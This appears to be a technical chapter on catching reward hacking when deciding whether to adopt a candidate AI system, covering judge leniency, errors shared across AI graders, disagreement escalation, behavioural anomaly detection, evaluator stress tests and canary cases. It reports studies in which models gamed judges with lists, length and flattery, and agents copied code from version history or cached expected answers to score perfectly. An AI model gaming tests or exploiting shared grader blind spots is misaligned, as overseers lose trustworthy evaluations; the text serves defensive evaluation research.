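Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy in a language model trained on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The model judged its answers without seeing reference answers, while a hidden check compared each final answer with the correct one. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but true accuracy stayed near 20%.

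The final gap was 74 points, but the judge was already very lenient before training, with a gap of 51 points, so training added about 23. Subtracting the incumbent's gap separates the judge's initial leniency from the increase during training. Both matter because a judge that passes most wrong answers needs replacing even if no candidate has yet exploited it.

Zhou also gives an exact formula for the gap between a pass/fail judge and the truth:

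gap = share of wrong answers × rate at which the judge accepts them − share of right answers × rate at which it rejects them.

The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left room for a gap of up to about 80 points. If a candidate answers 90% of questions correctly, the gap cannot exceed 10 points even if the judge accepts every wrong answer. A fixed limit of, say, 15 points would never stop that candidate, so the gap has to be interpreted alongside the candidate's accuracy.

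When the held-out grader is another AI judge, changes in the gap between the judges' scores are more informative than its size. In *Rubric Dropout*, a medical model's gap widened from 29 to 44 points during training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias can't explain that divergence, but the researchers add that the stronger judge's own errors might, if they change as the model changes.

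### How an average can hide an exploit

If an exploit works on ten of 500 test items, and on each of the ten raises the optimized metric by 3.0 units relative to the held-out graders, it adds only 0.06 to the average gap across the test set. If ordinary noise gives the gap on single items a standard deviation of 1.0, the average has a standard error of 0.045, so an increase of 0.06 looks like chance.

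The exploit is much easier to see in the largest gaps than in the average. If the noise is normally distributed, then out of 500 items, a sound candidate would have fewer than one with a gap above 3.0, while the exploiting candidate would have about six. The developers can read those six outputs, which would usually be quicker than collecting enough items to make the average conclusive.

Grouping helps when the exploit depends on a recognizable kind of item. If all ten cases fall among 25 database questions, the average gap in that group rises by 1.2, which is six times its standard error of 0.2. The developers should choose the groups before seeing the candidate's scores, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find one with a large gap by chance. A useful summary for the gate therefore includes at least the average signed gap, the number of items with very large gaps, and the average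 gap in each group.

An exploit that works on 2% of the test items may still matter a great deal, since real users may send many more items of that kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy on ordinary examples and yet dominate a system after optimization, because the search selects for those mistakes.

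Random errors tend to cancel in an average of signed gaps because some are positive and others negative. Variance cannot be negative, so random errors keep the average of the item-level variances above zero however many items the developers add. Calculating one variance from the graders' average scores avoids this, but it also cancels out opposing disagreements, such as when a judge overrates half the items and underrates the rest. Item-level variance is therefore worth keeping, provided the developers know its normal level for a sound candidate.

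### How well disagreement finds errors

These measures rely on graders tending to differ where at least one of them is wrong. Studies of uncertainty in machine learning have tested related ideas, mostly on single outputs.

The usual approach starts with an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task separately, often from different random starting points or samples of the data. The models agree where the data settle the answer, but their predictions spread out where the data are sparse because each model fills the gaps differently. The variance of the predictions can therefore be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to investigate this use of neural-network ensembles.

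The method worked less well with reward models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. To measure the members' errors exactly, they drew the labels from another model whose probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. In a separate test on human labels, training on the comparisons with the highest variance worked no better than training on randomly chosen ones.

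Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Their largest model had about 1.3 billion parameters and the task was narrow, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The suspected cause is still relevant to any panel built by giving one model several prompts.

Differences in strictness cause a further problem with reward models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, explain that human preferences determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to both scores leaves the preference unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison while giving very different scores, and the variance between them would wrongly suggest uncertainty. Subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's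 on each prompt, before comparing the reward models, avoids this.

Xu and colleagues used a single model that compares two answers directly and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair is from the model's training data. They sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but stronger AI judge, and compared the results with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly on two benchmarks.

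| Pairs sent to the stronger judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 68.0 |
| About 43%, at random | 89.1 | 77.1 |
| About 43%, the most uncertain | 91.6 | 81.9 |
| All | 92.3 | 88.1 |

With fewer than half of the calls, choosing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, compared with 36% and 45% for random choice. This is good evidence that an uncertainty signal can direct limited reviewing capacity, though the reviewer was another model and the decisions concerned pairs of answers. Xu and colleagues also used the method to train whole models. When uncertainty determined which 18% of comparisons went to the stronger judge, the trained model won 29.8% of its contests on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% when the choice was random. This small difference is weak support for using the signal on whole candidates.

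Agreement is a weaker guide to correctness than the designers of many pipelines assume. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants from a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The participants asked each model the same science or mathematics question 50 times. The rank correlation between the share of answers that matched the most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59 across conditions. The study measured agreement among one model's own answers, so it applies most directly to running one judge many times.

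The most self-consistent model gave the least useful signal. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cautions against treating the 48% as precise, because the participants did not record the model versions. Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 model were both 48% accurate, but the full model agreed with itself more often. In another small check, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where its agreement was high.

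Some of the agreement had nothing to do with the content. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the samples were too small to estimate the drop precisely. A judge that compares a candidate with an incumbent should therefore see each pair in both orders. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples with no increase in error.

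A test on newer models shows that disagreement can be a good sign of error even though agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of the same financial questions, with changes such as reordered options or different wording. A model was wrong 34% of the time when its answers varied noticeably between versions, and 5.8% of the time when they were consistent. But about 90% of the cases were consistent, so they contained 60% of all the errors. Reviewing only the inconsistent cases would therefore use reviewers' time well but miss most of the errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a stricter limit for panels, which is that graders' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the graders share.

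Graders also disagree on items that are hard to mark. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, human markers disagreed about the correctness of 27% of the answers on which two AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for answers on which the judges agreed. If a test set has many such items, graders will often disagree about any system's outputs, including the incumbent's. The gate should therefore have the same panel score the incumbent's outputs and look for items where the graders disagree more about the candidate's output than the incumbent's.

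## Exploits on which all graders agree

When all graders make the same error, every measure of their disagreement stays the same. Afrin and Shihab split a panel's error into two parts and show that disagreement depends on only one of them. The other part, which the graders share, remains after averaging, and a search for high scores can exploit it. Their algebra applies to scores for single outputs or whole candidates, but their experiments cover only single answers.

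### Shared and individual error

Suppose several graders score an output on a common scale, and the developers have already removed any constant offset. Each score is then the true quality plus an error. The error of grader *j* has two parts:

error of grader *j* = *c* + *uⱼ*.

The shared part, *c*, is the same for every grader. If all the graders favour long answers, a long answer has a positive *c*. The individual part, *uⱼ*, is specific to grader *j* and can arise, for example, when that grader misreads a table.

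When the panel averages its scores, the individual parts tend to cancel, but *c* remains in full. Disagreement does not reflect *c*, because it depends on how far each grader's score is from the panel's mean, and subtracting the mean removes *c* from every score.

Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent, but four graders share an error of 2.0 and have individual errors of 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Their measured gains are 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8. The average is 2.0 although the true gain is zero, and the variance across graders is only 0.025. For another candidate that also has no true gain, the shared error is zero and the individual errors are 2, −2, 1 and −1. The average is correct, but the variance is 2.5, a hundred times larger. The signed gap also fails to detect shared error, because that error raises the optimized metric and the held-out graders' scores equally.

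To see how the two parts trade off, let each of *J* graders have an error variance of 1, and let every pair of errors have correlation *ρ*. If the shared and individual parts are independent, the shared part has variance *ρ* and each individual part has variance 1 − *ρ*. Then

variance of the average error = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*J*

expected disagreement = (1 − *ρ*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

The two always add up to 1. With four graders they take these values:

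| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 |

As the correlation between four graders' errors rises from 0 to 0.9, their disagreement falls by 90% while the variance of their average error almost quadruples. A developer who saw only the disagreement would think the panel had become more reliable. By Kohli's measure, four graders with a correlation of 0.9 count as only 1.08 effective votes.

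Graders of different designs can still make many of the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language-model judges with two decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All five applied the same criteria to essays, dialogues and other submissions, with each verdict covering a single criterion, and human ratings served as the correct verdicts. On the most confident errors of Jev, one of the decision models, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of the overlap may reflect unstated rating conventions, since most of the judges marked lower than people did. Sending a decision model's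 least confident verdicts to a language model added at most 2.7 points to the accuracy of the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

Correlations between pairs of graders are also a poor guide to how often all the graders miss the same exploit. Suppose three graders each miss half of all exploits, and no two graders' misses are correlated. The share of exploits that all three miss can still be anything from zero to 25%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. In Chen's test, 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of competition mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The models were answering questions, not grading, and the 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but the result is still a good reason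 to use labelled cases to count directly how often all graders miss the same exploit.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If four graders all measure a gain of 2.0, their scores are the same whether the candidate improved by 2.0 or did not improve at all and the graders share an error of 2.0.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by the same reasoning. Let *h* be any quantity that varies from output to output and averages zero. Add *h* to the true quality of each output and subtract it from every grader's error:

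score = (quality + *h*) + (error − *h*).

No score changes, so nothing calculated from the scores changes either, including the average, the variance and the signed gap. But the shared error does change, and *h* can take any value. Adding graders or test items does not help, because *h* cancels from each new score as well.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in logical terms. Two graders who disagree about an item cannot both be right, but graders who agree on everything could have any level of accuracy. Disagreement can therefore support alarms that need no labels. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers. The first chose answer A 5 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Whatever the correct verdicts were, at least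 one grader must have been no more than 46% accurate on some type of verdict, so a requirement of 50% would trigger the alarm. Such alarms have no false positives, according to *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025). But if both graders had given the same totals, this alarm would not have triggered, because those totals would have been consistent with both graders being perfectly accurate.

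Assumptions about the graders' errors can replace some of the missing evidence. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses only the judges' scores to separate quality from shared influences, such as a preference for length. Its methods reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public benchmarks. One version assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges have in common. Search can break that assumption. If the candidates differ mainly in how far they exploit a preference shared by every judge, the method will count the exploit as quality. Where the assumption is doubtful, the researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated examples as an anchor.

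Noise in the anchor looks exactly like error shared by the whole panel. If developers use a stronger judge as the anchor and it underrates an output, every grader on the panel will seem to have overrated that output. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625, but an anchor with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. Developers can remove the anchor's noise from the estimate by adding a second anchor with independent errors, measuring the panel's error against each anchor, and taking the covariance of the two measurements. In the simulation, this gave an estimate of 0.623.

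An anchor that shares the panel's error causes the opposite problem. Subtracting its score cancels the shared error, so the panel looks sound. Afrin and Shihab therefore prefer two anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a held-out judge. Even an exact verifier may not help on a given task. On a set of programming problems, their small model failed every test suite, so the verifier gave its better and worse answers the same score.

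### How search enlarges a shared error

The optimizer's curse applies to a panel's average score as well. Let *v* be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with that variance. The probability that one candidate's error exceeds *t* is then at most exp(−*t*²/2*v*). With *K* candidates, the probability that any error exceeds *t* is at most *K* times as large. That limit equals 1 when

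*t* = √(2 *v* log *K*),

and it falls quickly for larger *t*. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's expected overstatement, the amount by which its average score exceeds its true quality, is at most this *t* plus any constant offset. The logarithm is the natural one.

| Candidates searched | Bound at correlation 0 | Bound at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.18 | 2.26 |
| 256 | 1.67 | 3.20 |

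These figures are for four graders with unit error variance. Searching sixteen times as many candidates raises the bound by 41%, because log *K* only doubles. Increasing the correlation between the graders' errors from 0 to 0.9 raises the bound by 92%. On average, choosing the winner instead of the best candidate in the search loses at most twice the bound in true quality.

The actual overstatement is usually well below the bound. In simulations with normally distributed errors, overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its own bound. The result also covers a search that uses earlier scores to propose later candidates, provided that, whatever the search has already found, the errors still average zero and are no more widely spread. An optimizer that has discovered a shared exploit violates this condition, because its later proposals will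 tend to carry the same positive error. Models trained against a judge are especially likely to violate it.

### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested a panel of five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and an exact check of the final answer determined whether each was correct. On the 120 problems set aside for testing, the answer with the highest average score across the panel was correct 10.0% of the time. That was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single reward models, and the panel also overstated the quality of its choices less. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%, so the panel still missed most of the problems that had a correct answer among the 32.

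One of the tested rules subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each answer's average score. It chose a correct answer 10.8% of the time, and the difference from the plain average was well within chance. The *CARE* method chose a correct answer 9.2% of the time, and its difference from the plain average was also within chance. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test could not have detected small differences between the rules.

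In a separate audit, moving from one reward model to four reduced the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 on the calibrated scale. The loss of quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62. The anchor was another reward model, whose errors affect both measurements.

The researchers then tried to issue a certificate, a statistical guarantee on how far the chosen answer's score could exceed its true quality. The procedure uses two answers to each problem, which removes anything constant within the problem. It estimates *v* using two anchors and adds a safety margin because the number of pairs is limited. With 80 pairs, the median estimate of *v* was 0.017 and the margin was 0.61. The certificate was valid, but the margin was so large that the guaranteed limit was the largest error the scale allowed in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and search size.

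The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it from 0.61 to 0.017 would take (0.61/0.017)² × 80, or roughly 100,000 pairs. That might be feasible for mathematics answers that a program can check. For an adoption gate, each pair would consist of two whole systems of known quality, and no team is likely to have more than a few of those.

### Exploits that survived an ensemble of reward models

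Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against ensembles of five reward models, so their evidence concerns whole systems. The reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and the study is now dated, but it documents several exploits that every reward model in an ensemble rewarded.

Their ensembles helped, especially when the members came from separately pretrained models. The researchers had each reward model or ensemble choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choices with summaries from the original system. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

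When the researchers trained systems directly against the separately pretrained ensembles, these habits survived:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training, the share was about 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post.
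- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

The members rewarded these habits because they had learned similar associations and extended them in the same direction. In the Reddit data, for example, people slightly preferred longer summaries. Training made the summaries far longer than those people had compared, and every reward model kept giving longer summaries higher scores. Ensembles of this kind tend to disagree about examples near the boundary between good and bad, but they underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data. In the news task, the system could easily get high scores from all the members by writing short, vague summaries, which contain little that could contradict the article.

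The ensemble failed even without complete agreement among its members. Training against a single member raised the share of lists to about 50% for three of the five members, and training against the ensemble's average had the same result. The reward models' rankings of outputs became less similar as training on the Reddit task went on, so a disagreement score might still have stopped some of these systems for other reasons.

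### What remains after disagreements are escalated

Zhou and Lin also used their altered claims to measure how many errors remain when a panel escalates its disagreements. The test had 300 true claims and 300 false ones for each type of alteration. One false claim moved a film's release date by two days, and all three judges accepted it. The judges first voted on every claim without references. Escalated claims went back to them with a trusted reference, and the new majority decided the verdict. The table gives averages over ten random test halves of the claims with altered numbers.

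| Claims checked against references | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | References per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | 20.1% | 76.2% | 47 |
| A random half | 21.2% | 79.2% | 50 |
| Those the majority accepted | 0% | 58.1% | 50 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 100 |

Sending claims to a reference check when graders disagreed cut false acceptance from 42.7% to 20.1%. The graders had agreed on all the remaining errors, so none of them had been checked. Checking every accepted claim eliminated these errors and required slightly more reference checks.

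Checking only accepted claims loses true ones, because the majority had wrongly rejected 41.9% of the true claims and this policy never revisits them. Escalating disagreements recovered some of these, raising acceptance of true claims to 76.2%. One compromise, which Zhou and Lin did not test, is to check every claim except those the graders unanimously reject. The rates in the table, together with the rate of unanimous acceptance, imply that this would accept 76.2% of the true claims and none of the false ones, using about 70 references per 100 claims.

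The pattern was similar for altered names, but the panel made fewer errors. The false acceptance rate fell from 11.9% to 3.5% when the judges escalated disagreements, and to zero when they checked every accepted claim.

The zeros depend on good references. Zhou and Lin gave the judges one sentence from a keyword search as the reference for each scientific claim, but the search missed the relevant evidence for 70% of the false claims. Checking accepted claims against these sentences still reduced false acceptance from 21.1% to 1.6%, the same rate as with full abstracts. However, the judges accepted only 29.5% of true claims, compared with 50.5% with the abstracts. With three sentences per claim, they accepted 2.1% of false claims and 32.6% of true ones. The judges apparently rejected most claims that the evidence did not confirm. This suggests that a gate with weak references may still stop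 exploits, but would also raise many false alarms.

Larger judges also accepted false claims unanimously. On the same 190 false scientific claims, a panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters accepted 44 by majority, 21 of them unanimously. The small panel had accepted 40, 10 of them unanimously. Escalating only the disagreements would therefore have missed more errors with the larger panel. When the larger panel checked its accepted claims against abstracts, only two false acceptances remained.

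### How much disagreement still catches

Disagreement is still useful. In Zhou and Lin's test, using it removed about half of the false acceptances on altered numbers and 71% of those on altered names. Afrin and Shihab also point out that it can identify ambiguous prompts, badly calibrated scores and cases where one more label would change the panel's verdict.

On altered names, checking claims at random left 7.4% of false claims accepted, while checking claims selected by grader disagreement left 3.5% and used slightly fewer references. On altered numbers, the two methods were nearly equal, as the table shows, because the graders agreed on so many errors that disagreement was little better than chance at finding them.

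Agreement can also be strong evidence when the graders' errors differ. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) asked four models from different families to solve the same problems independently. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the models were unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of their unanimous answers were right. Unanimous answers were right less often on graduate-level science questions (76.9%) and on a broad test with ten options per question (70.2%). Liu calls the share of problems on which every model gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors. It was 0.4% for the mathematics problems, 3.0% for the science questions and 14.3% for the broad test.

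Part of the difference comes from the form of the answers. Wrong answers to an open mathematics problem can vary widely, but wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are often the same. A pass/fail grader can be wrong in only one way, so all the graders that err on an item agree. Graders may therefore give a more useful signal if they work out their own answer before looking at the candidate's. Liu found something similar with code. Programs passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, and 52.9% of the time when the outputs differed.

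These studies measured errors that had not been selected to fool the graders. In Zhou and Lin's test, all three judges accepted 20.1% of the claims with altered numbers. If an optimizer tried eight alterations, each with an independent 20.1% chance of unanimous acceptance, there would be an 83% chance that all three judges accepted at least one. The optimizer would keep that one, because no other alteration could score higher. Disagreement caught half of the errors in the test, but it would catch far fewer of the errors an optimizer selected.

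## Extra alarms for candidates that every grader approves

When all the graders share an error, comparing their scores is not enough, so developers need other evidence. They can check accepted outputs against trusted references, but many tasks have none. They can also compare the candidate's behaviour with a trusted system's, test what its scores depend on, plant cases that no honest system can pass, and audit approved candidates at random.

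### Comparing behaviour with a trusted system

An exploit often changes what a system does, even when every grader approves the result. System-level anomaly detection measures how far the candidate's behaviour departs from a trusted system's, and the gate escalates large departures. The incumbent can serve as the trusted system if people have checked how it works.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this idea on agents that learned by trial and error to raise deliberately flawed numerical rewards. In a traffic simulator, the goal was short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Small models learned to merge their cars onto a busy highway. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

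The detector compares an unknown agent with a trusted one in five steps:

1. Run the unknown agent through the simulator several times. Each run is a *rollout*. Pan and colleagues used five rollouts for traffic and 32 for a simulated epidemic.
2. At regular intervals, record the agent's situation and its *action distribution*, the probability it gives to each possible action.
3. Put the trusted agent in the same situation and record its action distribution.
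4. Calculate the distance between the two distributions.
5. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

Using the same situations for both agents is important because in separate runs they would soon face different traffic, so a difference in their actions would mean little.

Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. Their version of the Hellinger distance is half the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all actions, where *p* and *q* are the two agents' probabilities for an action. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier for graders that give probabilities, here calculated from the two agents' distributions. Both measures are zero when the distributions are identical.

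In the epidemic simulator, an agent can tighten, keep or loosen restrictions each day. Suppose the unknown agent gives tightening a probability of 90% and keeping 10%, while the trusted agent gives them 10% and 90%. The Hellinger distance between the two agents is then 0.4. If this happens on 10 days out of 200 and the agents agree on the rest, the mean distance is only 0.02, but the range is 0.4. If the distance were 0.4 every day, the mean would be 0.4 and the range would be zero.

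The researchers rated each detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen problematic agent higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would get 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
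| Merging: goals wrongly weighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: only part of the road monitored | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed replaces journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: goals wrongly weighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector differed by task, so developers who don't yet know the exploit would not know which detector to choose. The samples were small, with 10 to 23 agents per task. The first task had seven problematic agents and three acceptable ones, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly. The results are now mainly of historical interest, although they concern whole systems.

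A larger test of a similar idea also had middling results. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained a model to imitate experts in games and robot simulators, then measured how far other agents departed from it. This measure had an AUROC of 72.1% on single runs that experts had labelled.

### Comparing language-model agents

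A language-model agent can write any command, so there is no short list of actions to compare. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) groups actions by purpose instead. A language model summarizes each action without its project-specific details, and a second model turns the summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together. The tool then highlights areas where one system's actions are much denser than the other systems', and a person reads examples from those areas.

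This method found a previously unknown exploit in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks agents to rewrite it. The original code was still in each project's version history. The map showed a cluster of version-history commands from one model, MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying the old code. After the maintainers removed the history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so each of these smaller drops is probably two tasks and could be partly due to chance.

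An AI judge might not have caught this. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar command from another benchmark, it said the command was routine until they described the exploit. Comparing systems doesn't require such a description, but if the incumbent copies old code as often as the candidate does, the map will show nothing unusual. Running the candidate on the same tasks with and without the suspected opportunity for an exploit avoids this problem.

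An AI judge can also make the comparison. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, which used synthetic transcripts, judges identified the type of exploit more reliably when honest transcripts made up 90% of the comparison group than when they made up 25%. A gate that shows a judge runs from both systems should therefore include many more from the incumbent than from the candidate.

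A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many exploits at a false-alarm rate a team can accept. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a monitor of agent runs. The monitor's AUROC was 97% when it could read the agent's reasoning and 92% when it saw only actions and their results. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of exploits with the reasoning and 44% without it.

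### Telling an exploit from a real improvement

The basic objection to anomaly detection is that real improvements also look unusual. An optimizer is supposed to find systems that behave differently from the incumbent, so a gate that stopped all of them would be useless.

In one game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Larger models flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game. Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. Both behaviours would look unusual compared with those of a small trusted model, but only the second is an exploit.

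Akter and colleagues examined 50 false alarms from their detectors in games and simulators, and 42% were useful new strategies. In one, a simulated running robot tried moving backwards, which eventually improved its energy efficiency by 12%. Ordinary work can also match a suspicious pattern. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recorded a suspicious search by all eight coding models on one task, but the task was to repair a failed software build, which involved inspecting the system's build configuration.

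The most useful test is to remove the suspected loophole and score the candidate again. If the developers fix the bug in the game, the stationary plane loses its advantage but the skilful one still scores well. Removing the version history from Commit0 worked the same way. The new environment should differ from the old one as little as possible, since removing useful tools would lower an honest candidate's score too.

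Whether a behavior counts as an exploit sometimes depends on what the developers want, so a person has to decide, as with GPT-4o's flattery. In the epidemic simulator, larger models tightened restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. But this also imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them, and the reward did not include the political harm of doing so.

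### Stress-testing the score

An *evaluator stress test* changes a feature that should not affect quality and checks whether the score changes. The test needs only one grader and does not rely on disagreement, so it can expose a preference that every grader shares. If all the graders favour lists, for example, rewriting a list as a paragraph will lower all their scores.

Akter and colleagues make ten altered copies of each output. Five change the format but keep the content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or removing headings, and stay within 5% of the original length. The other five keep the format but paraphrase the text or reduce it to its key information. Automatic checks reject format changes that alter the meaning, and 94.2% of the format changes passed. People who reviewed a sample agreed 87% of the time that the meaning was unchanged.

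Let *F* be the average fall in score when the format changes and *C* the average fall when the content changes. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the test calculates

*G* = *F* / (*F* + *C*)

and flags the output if *G* exceeds 0.6. In one example, a clear summary lost 0.08 from format changes and 0.15 from content changes, so *G* was 0.35 and the summary passed.

The score of a repetitive summary full of bullet points fell by 0.31 after format changes but rose by 0.12 after content changes. The rise makes *C* negative, so the formula gives a *G* of 1.63, although the paper describes *G* as lying between 0 and 1. Anyone who uses the test needs a rule for negative values, such as treating them as zero. The content changes are also a rather weak test, because a faithful paraphrase should barely affect a good answer's score. A small *C* therefore does not prove that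 anything is wrong. Deleting or falsifying an important fact would be a clearer test.

The researchers tested the method on language models in 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge. People labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The full pipeline combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Of the responses the pipeline flagged, 74.2% were exploits (precision), and it caught 78.6% of all exploits (recall). Another table in the paper puts these figures at 71.7% and 75.2%.

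The stress test modestly improved the pipeline's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.694 to 0.734. Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models scored 0.687 on the same responses. These results concern single outputs.

The early-warning result concerns whole models during training. Over ten checkpoints, the pipeline raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the last, and the alarm came at the fourth. Updating that correlation requires new human ratings, so the stress test alone might not give the same warning. A gate that tests only the finished candidate has no series of checkpoints to track.

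Stress tests miss exploits that still work after the test's changes. For example, turning a list into a paragraph doesn't remove a fabricated citation. In a separate evaluation, the stress test caught only 18.3% of fabricated citations, 14.2% of confident false claims and 11.7% of answers that flattered the user by agreeing. The detector that used human ratings caught between 67% and 71% of each type.

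Developers can test a whole candidate by applying the same changes to its outputs and the incumbent's. Suppose the candidate leads by 0.5 points, but only by 0.1 after developers convert both systems' outputs to plain paragraphs. Four-fifths of the lead then came from the format. The format may still be a real gain if users find it easier to read, so a person should look at the outputs before rejecting the candidate. The same method would have exposed the boilerplate that one of Wahi's optimizers added to raise a judge's score. Scoring the explanations again without it would have shown how little else had changed.

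### Canary cases

Canary cases are tests that no system can pass honestly, so a pass is evidence of an exploit or a leak. Wahi discovered their value by accident, when a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases contained a faulty one. Its expected answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, but some agents passed the case.

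The agents could read files, and earlier evaluation results were still in their workspace. They listed the directory, opened the cached results and copied the expected answer for the current case. One agent's recorded reasoning included the sentence "We will output this exact string." These runs scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox. On five other suites, runs with access to cached answers also scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

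Any number of graders that compared the outputs with the expected answers would have approved these runs. The copying is clear from the logs, but part of the difference may come from the loss of useful tools, because the clean sandbox lacked file tools as well as cached answers.

Wahi now plants canaries deliberately and treats a perfect score on the suite as an alarm. Checking the result on each canary is safer, because an agent that copied every answer but made one formatting mistake would score below 100% and not set off the alarm.

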